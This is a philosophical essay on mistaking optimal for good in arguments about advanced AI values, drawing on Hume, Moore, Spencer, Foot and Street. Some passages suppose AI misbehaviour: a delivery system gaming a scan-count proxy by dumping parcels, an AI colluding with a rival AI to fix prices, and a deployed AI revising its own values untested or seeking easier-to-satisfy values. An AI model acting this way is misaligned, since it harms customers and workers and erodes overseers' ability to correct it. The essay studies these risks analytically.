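# Mistaking what is optimal for what is good in arguments about the values of advanced AI

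## The step from optimal to good

Many arguments about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will value begin by claiming that cooperation, intelligence, economic growth or moral reasoning solves some problem better than the alternatives do, and that sufficiently advanced AI will therefore end up with it. They usually then move from "optimal" to "good", concluding that the AI's values will be good. Victorian writers on evolution drew the same inference from natural selection, and later writers have drawn it from markets, physics and machine learning. Sometimes a further premise makes the inference valid, but writers often leave that premise unstated.

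### Three delivery plans

Suppose a company uses an AI system to plan its delivery rounds, and scores each plan by how many parcels the drivers scan per hour. The system comes up with three plans. Plan A keeps the rounds as they are and scores 100. Plan B cuts the drivers' rest breaks and scores 120. Plan C has the drivers scan the parcels and then dump them, and scores 130.

Plan C is optimal, and there is nothing loose about using the word that way. Given a set S of available options and an objective O (the quantity by which someone scores them), an option x is optimal when O(x) ≥ O(y) for every y in S. The definition has two blanks in it, S and O, and "optimal" means nothing until someone has filled both. Fill O differently and the same three plans give a different winner:

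| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per hour | 100 | 120 | 130 | C |
| Parcels reaching customers per hour | 100 | 120 | 0 | B |
| Parcels reaching customers per hour, no plan to cut breaks | 100 | excluded | 0 | A |

All three verdicts are true at once. Whether C is a good plan is a separate question, which the company can't answer by doing more arithmetic on scans. It also can't calculate which objective to use without first choosing an objective for scoring objectives, and then the same question comes up about that one.

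The scanner count is a proxy, which people measure because it usually goes along with something they care about. Lassi Jakola notes in the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review* that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright followed Wittgenstein in separating criterion tests of a skill from symptom tests. Passing a criterion test is part of having the skill, whereas passing a symptom test is only evidence of it. A scan is a symptom of a delivery. As long as drivers scan parcels only on the doorstep, more scans mean more deliveries. But a search for the highest scan count isn't limited to plans that meet this condition, and plan C doesn't meet it.

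Better measurement solves only part of this problem. A camera on every doorstep would rule out plan C, but plan B would then win, and it really does deliver 120 parcels an hour to people who want them. The problem with plan B is what it does to the drivers. Von Wright (1963), in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness*, observed that English has two opposites of "good" for tools. A hammer whose handle keeps breaking is *poor* because it serves its purpose badly, while one that drives nails very efficiently might still be *bad* if it tends to damage the wood. Plan B is bad without being poor, and no improvement in the proxy for deliveries will reveal that.

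### Kinds of goodness

"Plan B is good" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that the drivers under plan B are good *at* delivering, which is skill, or that the plan is good *for* delivering, which is instrumental goodness. Both are forms of functional goodness, the kind a sharp knife has. It can also mean that the plan is good for somebody (perhaps the customers, though probably not the drivers), that it is worth having for its own sake, or that adopting it is morally good.

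Judgments of functional goodness are matters of fact, which is probably why "optimal" sounds authoritative. Von Wright describes a man carving meat who calls one knife better than another because it is sharper. His judgment rests on two claims. The first is that sharper knives cut more smoothly, which is a causal claim and might be false for some materials. The second is that the smoother-cutting knife is better, which is logically true given that the man wants smooth slices. Because he can be mistaken about the first claim, his judgment is objectively true or false. Similarly, someone who calls plan C the best plan for raising the scan count is stating a fact.

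The purpose, though, was assumed. Von Wright's next chapter, *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, treats judgments of usefulness as purely causal, and the value of the end as "totally irrelevant" to them. There can be good means to bad ends, as he puts it in *Good and Action*. Judgments about what is good for a living being also include a claim about that being's welfare. Someone who holds that rest breaks are good for drivers is making the causal claim that breaks reduce exhaustion and the non-causal claim that being less exhausted is part of a driver's welfare. Oil is good for a car only in a manner of speaking, because the car has no life that could go well or badly, and any good the oil does is for the owner.

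People can value something for its own sake even if it isn't valuable in itself. Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, distinguished two contrasts that philosophers tend to conflate. The contrast between ends and means concerns whether people value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else, while the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether the thing's value comes from itself or from another source. Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepted the separation but amended it. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone valued it, so "instrumental" must describe a way things *have* value as well as a way people value them. Her examples also show that people can value a thing in a way that doesn't match the value it has. A miser values money for its own sake although it is valuable only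 as a means, and a schemer values a person only for her uses although she has value in herself. An AI's final values, meaning whatever it values for its own sake, could be as misplaced as the miser's.

These kinds of goodness may still be related. David Wiggins (2009) looked for an order in von Wright's list, built around one central case, the faring well of a being. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, makes the stronger claim that everything good is good for someone, and is good because of that. For example, a good hammer has to be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for a person to swing. It is good because of what it enables a creature with arms and hands to do.

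Even if Korsgaard is right that functional goodness always leads back to somebody's good, that does not get us from "optimal" to "good". In her own example, a steely heart and a steady aim are good for a man who hopes to make his living as an assassin, but nobody should train him in them for that reason. On her view, calling something good without qualification means having decided that it is worth bringing about, provided some right action can do so. Plan C may be very good for a manager whose bonus depends on scans without being good in that sense.

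### What Hume ruled out

The classic warning about this kind of inference comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that in every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a while about God or human affairs in sentences built on "is", then suddenly switches to sentences built on "ought". Readers hardly notice the change, but "ought" expresses a new relation, and Hume thought the author should explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are entirely different from it.

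Scholars disagree about how strong a claim Hume was making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no "ought" follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis now known as Hume's Law. Others read the passage as a point about strict demonstration, which would leave room for probable arguments from fact to value. Still others read it as a point about how people first get the ideas of virtue and vice, which is through feeling. Hsueh Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* argues for a stronger reading than any of these, that Hume meant to exclude every form of inference from "is" to "ought".

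Even the purely logical thesis needs careful wording, because in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found counterexamples to the simple version. Charles Pigden (2025) gives one of them in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*. The premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If that either/or sentence is a moral one, an "ought" has followed from an "is". If it is not, then it can be combined with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and the two together entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

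Russell's repair relies on keeping all the facts fixed and changing only which worlds count as ideal. In the standard logic of obligation, "A ought to happen" is true when A happens in every ideal world, so such a change can make a true normative sentence false, while a true descriptive sentence stays true. For example, "Plan C scores 130 and no plan scores higher" stays true whatever the ideals are, but "The company ought to adopt plan C" can become false. The first sentence therefore does not entail the second, because premises do not entail a conclusion that can be false while they are true.

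The theorem has an exception clause for cases where the premises leave the conclusion true under every choice of ideals. Prior's first tea argument falls under it. (His second fails instead because its premises, taken together, are not purely descriptive.) So does a case Russell discusses in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. If "ought" implies "can", then the fact that no fleet could deliver a thousand parcels an hour implies that the company is not obliged to. Facts about performance can therefore rule out an obligation, even though a high score by itself cannot create one.

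One can still argue from "optimal" to "good" by adding a bridge premise, which connects the two, but the inference is only as good as that premise. For example, one could argue that plan C has the highest scan count, that the company ought to adopt whichever plan has the highest scan count, and that it therefore ought to adopt plan C. This argument is valid, and although its bridge premise is absurd, it is stated openly, so a reader can reject it. If an ambulance service scores its dispatch plans by how many patients survive, the bridge premise is that more survivors are better, other things being equal, and hardly anyone will object to that.

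A defender might offer optimality only as *evidence* of goodness, and Hume's Law, read as a thesis about deduction, does not rule that out. But treating optimality as evidence also requires a belief connecting the two, such as "plans with high scan counts are usually good plans". That belief was reasonable for the plans the company had been using, but it did not hold for plan C, which the search selected because its score was extreme.

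It would also be a mistake to conclude from Hume's Law that moral claims are mere opinion. Pigden points out that nobody can deduce claims about the future from claims about the past either, and nobody infers that claims about the future are neither true nor false. So a moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, can accept the law without embarrassment. (G. E. Moore's open question argument of 1903 is a different objection, aimed at definitions of the word "good".)

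In a less famous passage in the same part of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to ...". Anyone who believes that moral truths bind every rational mind must show that such truths exist and, separately, that perceiving them would move every such mind. Hume did not think anyone could show the second without experience of the minds in question. The modern orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, reflects a similar doubt about AI.

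### The argument line by line

Using those distinctions, we can write out the argument that "optimal" is supposed to support. Let X be cooperation, for example, and O be profit.

1. X scores highest on objective O.
2. Selection will push advanced AI towards high scores on O.
3. So advanced AI will do X.
4. So advanced AI will want X for its own sake. *(The motivational step, from line 3.)*
5. X is good. *(The evaluative step, from line 1.)*
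6. So advanced AI will value the good.

"Selection" here means any process, such as evolution, markets or the training of AI systems, that keeps or copies what scores well and drops the rest.

The first three lines can go wrong in ordinary ways. A push towards high scores may not reach the highest one. Line 1 also depends on having thought of all the options. Someone who had listed only plans A and B would have confidently predicted that the delivery system would choose B, and would have been wrong.

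The motivational step goes from what an AI does to what it wants for its own sake. An AI might cooperate because cooperation currently serves some other goal, or from a trained habit with no goal behind it. The step is not a silly one. Presumably the miser began by wanting money for what it would buy, and then the means turned into an end. Whether that happens in a given kind of AI is a question about how that kind of AI works, and watching it cooperate while cooperation pays will not settle the matter, since an AI that wants cooperation as a means and one that wants it as an end will behave alike. They part company when cooperation stops paying. (Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means, supports predictions like line 3 and leaves line 4 where it was.)

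The evaluative step needs the bridge premise that whatever scores highest on O is good. Authors seldom defend that premise, perhaps because they have chosen an X that everybody already likes. Cooperation is often good, but when it is, line 5 is true for reasons unrelated to line 1 or to whether cooperation is optimal. A simple check is to run the same argument with an X that nobody likes. If deceiving customers turns out to be the most profitable policy, the bridge premise implies that it is good.

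Even if lines 4 and 5 are both true, line 6 does not follow in the sense most readers will give it, because an AI can want something that happens to be good without caring whether it is good. Suppose an AI wants cooperation for its own sake, and a rival firm's AI invites it to fix prices. It accepts because fixing prices is a form of cooperation, whereas an AI that cared whether its cooperation was good would have a reason to hesitate.

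Von Wright ran into the same gap when he tried to define a morally good act. He first proposed that an act is morally good if it does good to at least one being and harms none. He gave this up, chiefly because it left out what the agent intends and foresees. A person can do good without meaning to or even knowing it, and it seems absurd to give moral credit for that. This does not mean an AI ought to consult a theory of goodness before every action. A man who visits his friend in hospital because he is fond of her is no worse than one who goes because visiting the sick is good. The difference in motive matters when circumstances change and what the AI wants is no longer good.

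### Borrowed words

The gaps are fairly easy to see when the argument is written out like that, but much harder to see in the literature, partly because the technical terms of optimization are largely ordinary words for good things. "Optimal", for example, comes from the Latin for "best".

"Utility" has changed meaning the most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume (1711—1776)* credits Hume with bringing the word into moral vocabulary, where it referred to the useful consequences of actions. Later, the utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill understood it in terms of happiness. In modern decision theory, a utility function only represents an agent's preferences as numbers, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. A torturer has a utility function in the same sense as a nurse does. Saying that an agent "maximizes expected utility" therefore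 means that it pursues its own preferences consistently, and does not imply that anyone is better off.

In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly its expected success in leaving offspring, so a worm that blinds its human hosts can be extremely fit. In ordinary English, "fitness" suggests health, or being suited to something worthwhile.

These two words make the evaluative step easy to miss, and "reward" does the same for the motivational step. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. A person who gets a reward usually gets something he wanted, but a system trained this way may not have come to want anything, and if it has, it may want something other than the reward.

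The term "value function" blurs both steps. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation s is the total reward the system can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less: V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where each r is a reward, E marks an expected value and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later terms. If the delivery system is trained with scans as its reward, a full van parked next to a quiet ditch is a high-value situation.

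"The system's value function is highest where agents cooperate", "the system values cooperation" and "cooperation is valuable" are three different claims, although they sound alike and each might be true. The first is about expected reward, the second about what the system wants, and the third about what is worth wanting. Replacing "value function" with "expected future scans" in the first claim removes the temptation to infer the other two from it.

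## Evolutionary success and good functioning in ethics, from 1879

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer, the English writer who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", argued from "more evolved" to "better" and pointed out the premise that connects them. Philosophers often treat him as the standard example of someone who made this step without noticing, which is a little unfair. His argument fails mostly because the premise is too weak to support his conclusion and he had poor evidence for it.

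### Spencer's argument

Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends. Animals with more evolved conduct are better at staying alive and at raising their young. But as long as creatures live by eating or robbing one another, one creature's success is another's failure. Spencer inferred that conduct can reach the limit of its evolution only in permanently peaceful societies, where people pursue their own ends without getting in each other's way and also help each other. (Readers who associate him with ruthless competition may find this surprising.)

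Spencer then asked what people mean by "good". A good knife cuts, a good gun carries far and true, and a bad umbrella lets in the rain. Even a jump is good if it achieves its purpose. In each case, Spencer concluded, "good" means well adjusted to an end. This is functional goodness, and he thought moral goodness was the same thing applied to more ends. A man's acts affect his own life, his children's and other people's. The acts we call best serve all of these at once, and they are also the acts Spencer had just described as most evolved.

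At this point he asked whether he had assumed anything, and answered that he had assumed that life is worth living. Someone who thinks life is a misfortune must condemn whatever prolongs it. Spencer believed that pessimists and optimists nevertheless agree on the test, which is whether life brings more pleasure than pain. His argument therefore runs:

1. More evolved conduct produces more life, in oneself, one's offspring and other people.
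2. Life is good if it contains more pleasure than pain, and bad if it contains more pain than pleasure.
3. Life does contain more pleasure than pain.
4. So more evolved conduct is better conduct.

He argued for line 2 mainly by imagining the effects of wrongdoing reversed. He asked whether anyone would condemn assault if gashes and bruises felt pleasant and left people fitter for work, or whether theft would be a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and improved his prospects. Spencer thought that moralists who call certain conduct good in itself make the same mistake as a miser who forgets what money is for.

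Spencer's best support for line 3 was natural selection. Creatures that enjoyed what harmed them and disliked what helped them would soon have died out, so the survivors must generally take pleasure in acts that sustain life. He explained apparent counterexamples, such as drunkards and gamblers, by arguing that human feelings had adapted to tribal warfare and not yet to peaceful industry. He expected the mismatch to shrink.

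This reasonably explains why food tastes good, but it concerns how acts feel relative to one another, whereas line 3 concerns the total. Suppose one animal's feelings stand at −10 when it is starving and −2 when it has eaten, while another's stand at −2 and +6. Eating improves each animal's feelings by 8, so both will presumably look for food equally hard, and selection will not favor either. Yet the first animal never has a pleasant moment. Spencer had a partial answer, because he believed that pain in general lowers vitality. (He cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who found that a dog's bile stopped flowing when he spoke to it angrily.) If that is right, constant misery is a handicap and selection should reduce it. How much it does so is an empirical question, and the reduction may be small in species whose young mostly die within days of hatching.

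### Huxley on the fittest

In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley accepted that the moral sentiments had probably evolved. But the immoral sentiments had evolved too, he argued, so thieves and murderers had as much natural sanction as philanthropists. Evolution might explain how people came to have good and evil tendencies, but it gave them no better reason than they already had to prefer the good ones. Similarly, biologists might one day fully explain the sense of beauty, but that would not make anything more or less beautiful.

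He also suspected that people were persuaded partly by the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best", and "best" has a moral flavour. In nature, what is fittest depends on the conditions. In the terms used for the delivery plans, "fittest" has a blank for the environment. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If it warmed enough, only the inhabitants of a tropical jungle could live beside the Thames.

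Those points count against any attempt to infer that something is good because it survives. Huxley then made a stronger claim, that virtue is in all respects opposed to whatever brings success in the struggle for existence, so that ethical progress consists in fighting the "cosmic process". This is hard to believe because parental care is virtuous and also helps people leave descendants. It would also be odd to treat success in the struggle as evidence that a trait is bad after arguing that it is not evidence that the trait is good.

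Huxley conceded in a note that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic one. The American philosopher John Dewey (1898) built a reply on this in his own *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that the conditions people now have to fit include society itself, with its institutions and ideals, and that whoever is fittest under *all* of those conditions is also the best. But as with Huxley's lichens, the fittest in a society need not be the best. In a police state, the people best adapted to the existing institutions may be the informers. Dewey's argument holds only where the institutions and ideals are already good, and someone has to judge whether they are before relying on it.

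### Moore's open question

Spencer had stated his premise about pleasure, but he had also written as if the facts of evolution settled a good deal by themselves. The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, offered a general argument against defining "good" in terms of such facts. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose "good" means N, where N is a description such as "pleasant" or "more evolved".
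2. Then "This is N, but is it good?" only asks whether something that is N is N, and anyone who understands the words can see that the answer is yes.
3. In fact people who know perfectly well that a thing is N can still sensibly ask whether it is good.
4. So "good" does not mean N.
5. The same thing happens whatever description we try, so "good" has no definition of this kind.

Moore's example is the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, "Is A good?" means "Do we desire to desire A?", which sounds plausible. The question "Is it good to desire to desire A?" is also easy to understand, but under the definition it means "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and nobody who wonders whether a desire is good has anything so complicated in mind.

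According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore also put the point another way. If "good" meant "pleasant", people who call pleasure good would be saying only that pleasure is pleasure, but they plainly mean more than that.

Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire may be good, and even that everything good may be something we desire to desire. But these are substantial claims that have to be argued for. Likewise, anyone who concludes that Plan C is good because it has the highest scan count has to argue for that step. If Moore's argument works, they can't leave out the bridge premise on the grounds that "good" simply means "highest-scoring", though some bridge premise may still be true.

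In the book's next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore turned to Spencer, who had written that the theory of evolution implies that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore pointed out that in his first two chapters Spencer had tried to show only that such conduct is more evolved. He gave no argument there that more evolved conduct is better, and he seemed unaware that he had left out this most essential step. Moore called this the naturalistic fallacy, his name for identifying goodness with some other property.

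Moore then admitted that Spencer's main view was the hedonism of his third chapter, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. For a hedonist, the direction of evolution can at most be a guide to where the pleasure is. Moore's objection to this version is less famous than the fallacy but more damaging: lines 1 to 3 of the argument do not entail line 4. Suppose one way of living supports 1,000 people with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure each, and another supports 100 people with a surplus of 20 each. The larger population has more life, all of it worth living, so it meets Spencer's two conditions. But a hedonist has to prefer the smaller population, because its total surplus is 2,000 units and the larger one's is 1,000.

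To repair the argument, Spencer would need to show that more evolved conduct is *always* more pleasant on the whole, which Moore called an extremely difficult generalisation to prove. Alternatively, he could say that more life is better for its own sake, even when it brings no extra pleasure, but then his claim that evolution leads to the good would again have no support.

Moore was also unconvinced by the imaginary cases of pleasant bruises and cheerful victims of theft. At most, they show that pain is bad as far as it goes and pleasure good as far as it goes, not that nothing else matters.

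### Frankena's objection and the case of water

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question. A hedonist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" also thinks that "It is pleasant, but is it good?" is a closed question, however open it may sound. He will therefore reject step 3, and Moore cannot use it to refute him without assuming that the hedonist is wrong.

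Moore answered that, unlike "A bachelor is an unmarried man", "Pleasure is good" does not look like a tautology. But appearances may mislead. If every correct analysis of a concept had to look trivial, no analysis could teach anyone anything, yet some do. People can evidently use a concept for years without being able to define it, and "good" might be such a concept.

The best reply to this goes back to W. D. Ross in 1930. When we accept an analysis, we usually come to see after a while that it only spells out what we meant all along. This never seems to happen with "good". Even people convinced that only pleasure is good can think about both concepts for as long as they like and still find "Pleasure is good" a claim that somebody could dispute. This seems to be decent evidence for Moore's step 3, though not the conclusive proof he thought he had.

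A more damaging objection, dating from the 1970s, is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" do not mean the same, so a person could understand both and still wonder whether water is H2O. That question was open in Moore's sense until chemists settled it by experiment. Similarly, "good" and "pleasant" might be different concepts that pick out the same property. Moore did not distinguish concepts from properties, so he had no argument against this possibility.

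Moore's defenders have replied that goodness is not like water. Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water has a gap, since water is whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what is in lakes and rivers, and H2O turned out to fill that gap. On his view, the concept of goodness has no such gap, because to be good is just to be good, rather than to be whatever plays some such role.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. On another planet, the liquid in the lakes is not H2O, but people call it "water". When they say "Water is not H2O", they do not contradict us, because they are talking about a different liquid. Suppose also that a different property plays the explanatory role there that goodness plays on our planet, and that people there say "Keeping promises is not good". They do seem to contradict us. If "good" worked like "water", they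 would not, because they would be talking about a different property.

Philosophers have reached no consensus on any of this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The water reply, however, supports the inference from "optimal" to "good" less than it seems to. Chemists established that water is H2O by finding out what explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes, not by pointing out that nobody had ruled it out. Anyone who thinks that goodness is what selection favours needs comparable evidence. A more basic problem is that "optimal" names a different property for every objective, whereas H2O is one property. Goodness therefore cannot be identical to optimality in general. It would have to be identical to scoring highest on some particular objective, and the argument would then be about which one.

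Later critics of moral realism, following Hume, often explained the open question by saying that judging a thing good involves being motivated to pursue it, and that no description can guarantee this motivation. This view is a form of moral internalism, and it also bears on the motivational step. Moore did not rely on it. He thought people "hardly ever" judge a thing good without some attitude of will towards it, but he denied that the two always go together.

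### Good of its kind

Peter Geach attacked Moore from another direction in the paper *Good and Evil* (1956). A red book is both red and a book, but a big flea is not both big and a flea, because fleas are animals and it would then be a big animal. The standard for "big" depends on the noun it modifies, and Geach argued that the same is always true of "good". A good burglar who is also a father need not be a good father. In his view, a thing cannot be simply good, only a good so-and-so, and "Is it good?" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody supplies a noun.

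*Peter Geach's Ethics* (Nieswandt, 2018) recounts how Geach started from this uncontroversial point of grammar and within ten pages had rejected two major schools. Moore's school treats goodness as a property that no natural science could study. Expressivism holds that people who call a thing good are expressing an attitude towards it, not describing it.

Geach's account provides a defensible bridge premise for the evaluative step. When a noun names something with a function, like "knife" or "ambulance", it sets an objective, and whatever scores highest on that objective is the best of its kind. But the conclusion must still include the noun. Plan C is an excellent scan-raising plan, but it does not follow that it is excellent without qualification.

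"Good" and "bad" may not always need a noun to set the standard. People can call a nuclear missile a bad thing even if it hits its target, and "Pain is bad" doesn't mean that pain is a poor specimen of something. Geach could look for a suitable noun phrase in each case, such as "a bad thing for a government to build", but he thought that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to set a standard. These sentences may be confused, as his view implies, or people may understand them perfectly well and his account may cover only part of the language.

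Ethics also needs a standard for human beings, and being human is not a job. Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) is the most developed attempt to supply one. She began with plants and animals, and drew on Michael Thompson's work on sentences such as "Wolves hunt in packs". Such a sentence is not a statistic, since it stays true even if most wolves alive today are in zoos. It describes how wolves live. From there her method goes as follows:

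1. Describe how members of the species characteristically keep themselves alive, develop and reproduce.
2. Work out which features and activities play a part in that life. (A peacock's tail does, because it attracts mates, whereas a patch of colour on some other bird may do nothing.)
3. Derive norms, for example that a deer should be swift and an owl should see in the dark.
4. Judge individuals by the norms. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt has something wrong with it, much as a lame wolf does.

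Foot held that moral evaluation of human beings has the same structure. Humans live by cooperating, by teaching their children and by relying on each other's word, so a person who can't be trusted is defective *as a human being*. Geach had remarked that people need virtues as bees need stings. A person may die because he acted justly, just as a bee may die from using its sting.

Foot's standard also does not reduce to counting consequences. She discusses the explorer Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. Maclay kept his promise even when the man was asleep and would never have found out. In Foot's view he acted well, because human life depends on people who treat their word as binding even when breaking it would do no visible harm.

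Foot's view also differed from Spencer's. Biologists who call a feature an adaptation make a claim about the history of the species, whereas Foot asked what part the feature plays in the life its members lead now. She did not equate human good with surviving and reproducing either, and in her view a person who chooses to have no children is not thereby defective.

### Parasites, torturers and machines

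Foot's defenders can accept that a parasitic worm that is good at getting into human eyes is a good worm. Natural goodness, as she understood it, belongs to an individual as a member of its species and has nothing to do with whether it is useful or welcome to anyone else. The judgment gives us no reason to protect the worm. (A doctor who kills it is not making a mistake about worms.)

The defenders give a different answer about torturers. "Torturer" is the name of a job, like "burglar", so a good torturer is one who is good at torturing. But he is also a human being, and by the standard for human beings he is a bad one. The defenders say that this standard takes priority because he could give up the job and still be a human being.

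Foot's argument works only if the human form of life supports kindness and not cruelty. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which brings the mothers back into season. By her method, a male that spares the cubs seems to be a defective lion. Humans have also long massacred their neighbours, and this may well have helped some of our ancestors. Foot therefore has to explain why a merciful human is not defective in the same way.

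The defenders reply that history doesn't settle what plays a part in human life, and that what matters about the human form of life is that people act for reasons and can ask how it would be good to live. That is plausible, but the reply then relies heavily on our judgments about which ways of living are good, and a reader who had hoped to derive those judgments from facts about the species has some reason to complain.

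John McDowell raised a related difficulty in 1995 with a story about a wolf that acquires the power of reason. It understands that wolves need to hunt together. It can also step back and ask why *it* should bother, when it could let the others hunt and eat just as well. Knowing what wolves need does not answer the question. Foot's answer for human beings was that the question asks for a reason, and that counting a promise as a reason is part of what it is for a human being to reason well. She denied that there is some other, purely self-interested standard of rationality that morality has to satisfy first. (Other philosophers have tried to derive norms from agency as such, which would cover every rational agent and not just human ones.)

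The first difficulty in calling an AI good is deciding what kind of thing it is, since that determines the standard. If it is a tool, the standard comes from the purpose people made it for. A good delivery planner plans deliveries well, and by the same standard a good AI torturer tortures well. If instead a population of AI systems maintained and copied itself long enough to count as a form of life, its members could be good or defective by that form's own standard, and humans might be to them what hosts are to parasitic worms. In neither case does the fact that an AI functions superbly imply that anyone else should be glad of it.

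This isn't a problem for Foot's defenders, since the theory was never supposed to show that good specimens of other kinds would be good for us. It still applies to the engineers, who are human and can act well or badly in deciding what to build. But it doesn't support the motivational step, because Foot's norms are standards that individuals can fail to meet, as slow deer and cruel people do. We therefore couldn't use a norm for a kind of AI to predict what any particular AI will want.

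### Street's dilemma

Spencer, Dewey and Foot used facts about life to support claims about value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street used such facts to argue against realism about every kind of value, including moral value.

She began by claiming that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Most people think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Ancestors with these tendencies left more descendants. If humans had evolved differently, they would presumably have valued different things. Charles Darwin had suggested in 1871 that if people were raised like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

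Street then asked the realist how this influence is related to the independent truths about value.

If selection has pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth, those values would be near the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Reflecting on those values doesn't solve the problem, because people assess some value judgments in the light of others, and selection has shaped those as well.

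The other possibility is that there *is* a relation, because ancestors who grasped the truths about value survived and reproduced more successfully. Street thought this a bad scientific hypothesis, because a simpler one explains the same facts. People who feel bound to look after their children do look after them, and the children survive. This explanation works equally well whether or not there are any independent truths for parents to grasp.

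She concluded that realists must either accept that their value judgments are probably mostly wrong or give up realism. She recommended replacing realism with constructivism, the view that truths about value depend on what would follow from the attitudes people already have.

Arguments like this are known as evolutionary debunking arguments. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) illustrates the idea with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. If Street is right, learning that selection made us value something is like learning about the pill. Hume's Law left open the suggestion that evolutionary success is at least *evidence* of goodness, but Street's argument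 would undercut that suggestion.

Realists have mostly replied by looking for a third factor that explains why evolved values would match true values even though neither causes the other. David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), proposed that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection has given people values that tend to promote survival, so if survival is good, many of those values will be roughly correct, and the match is not an unexplained coincidence.

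David Copp had offered a different explanation in 2008. On his theory, the true moral code is the one that would best enable a society to meet its needs, and selection could well have favoured dispositions that help societies do that.

Street objects that such replies rely on a value judgment that her argument had already called into question. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Copp assumes that morality is for meeting a society's needs. Realists answer that no source of belief can be shown to be reliable without relying on it. Nobody can show that eyesight is generally reliable, for example, without at some point trusting what people have seen. Other critics add that Street's standard, applied everywhere, would debunk far too much. The central disagreement is whether someone defending their moral beliefs as a whole may use any of them as premises.

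Enoch's premise that survival is at least somewhat good is a bridge premise, and a more modest one than Spencer's. Even if Enoch is entitled to it, it doesn't automatically apply to other forms of selection. A realist who wanted to make the same argument about moral judgments produced by a training process would need to show that what the process rewarded is also at least somewhat good. There would be no reason to expect that if the process rewarded scans.

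### Choosing and keeping an AI's values

Dale and Saad apply debunking to the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that AI systems act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals assume that these values should be human preferences. But if selection shaped some of those preferences regardless of their merit, giving them to a powerful AI would preserve the errors and might amplify them.

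The argument can be global or local. Local versions apply to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to rank humans above other animals. For example, suppose engineers want an AI to follow a compromise among everyone's preferences, but leave out those of digital minds because people feel that such minds matter less. If people feel that way only because of which creatures their ancestors could cooperate with, the exclusion loses its justification, and the engineers should reconsider whose preferences to include.

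In the global version that Dale and Saad use as an illustration, the conclusion is that all our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. This is more than the baobab story supports, since the pill leaves you with an unjustified belief that may still be true. Engineers who accepted the conclusion could not avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is correct, because the argument also applies to the value judgment that an AI should follow the correct theory. Dale and Saad regard global arguments as arguably the least plausible kind, but they point out that even a doubtful argument can matter if it makes people less confident in their values. Giving up realism, as Street did, may not help either, because evolved minds also came up with the theory that values depend on our attitudes.

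Keeping an AI's values stable is another difficulty. An AI that first encounters debunking arguments after its release might revise its values in ways that nobody tested. Hiding the arguments from it probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could reconstruct them, and if it noticed the gap it might infer that its designers had something to hide. Training it to accept them is risky too, because an AI that had learned to discard prejudice against animals as a relic of tribal life might go on to discard the special concern that people have for friends and family. It might even look for arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy. And it would know that its values came from humans, who often influence each other's values in ways that have little to do with the truth.

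Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, provided that human overseers can still correct it. People can later correct an AI that wrongly resists a good argument, but a powerful AI that wrongly accepts a bad one could do irreversible harm.

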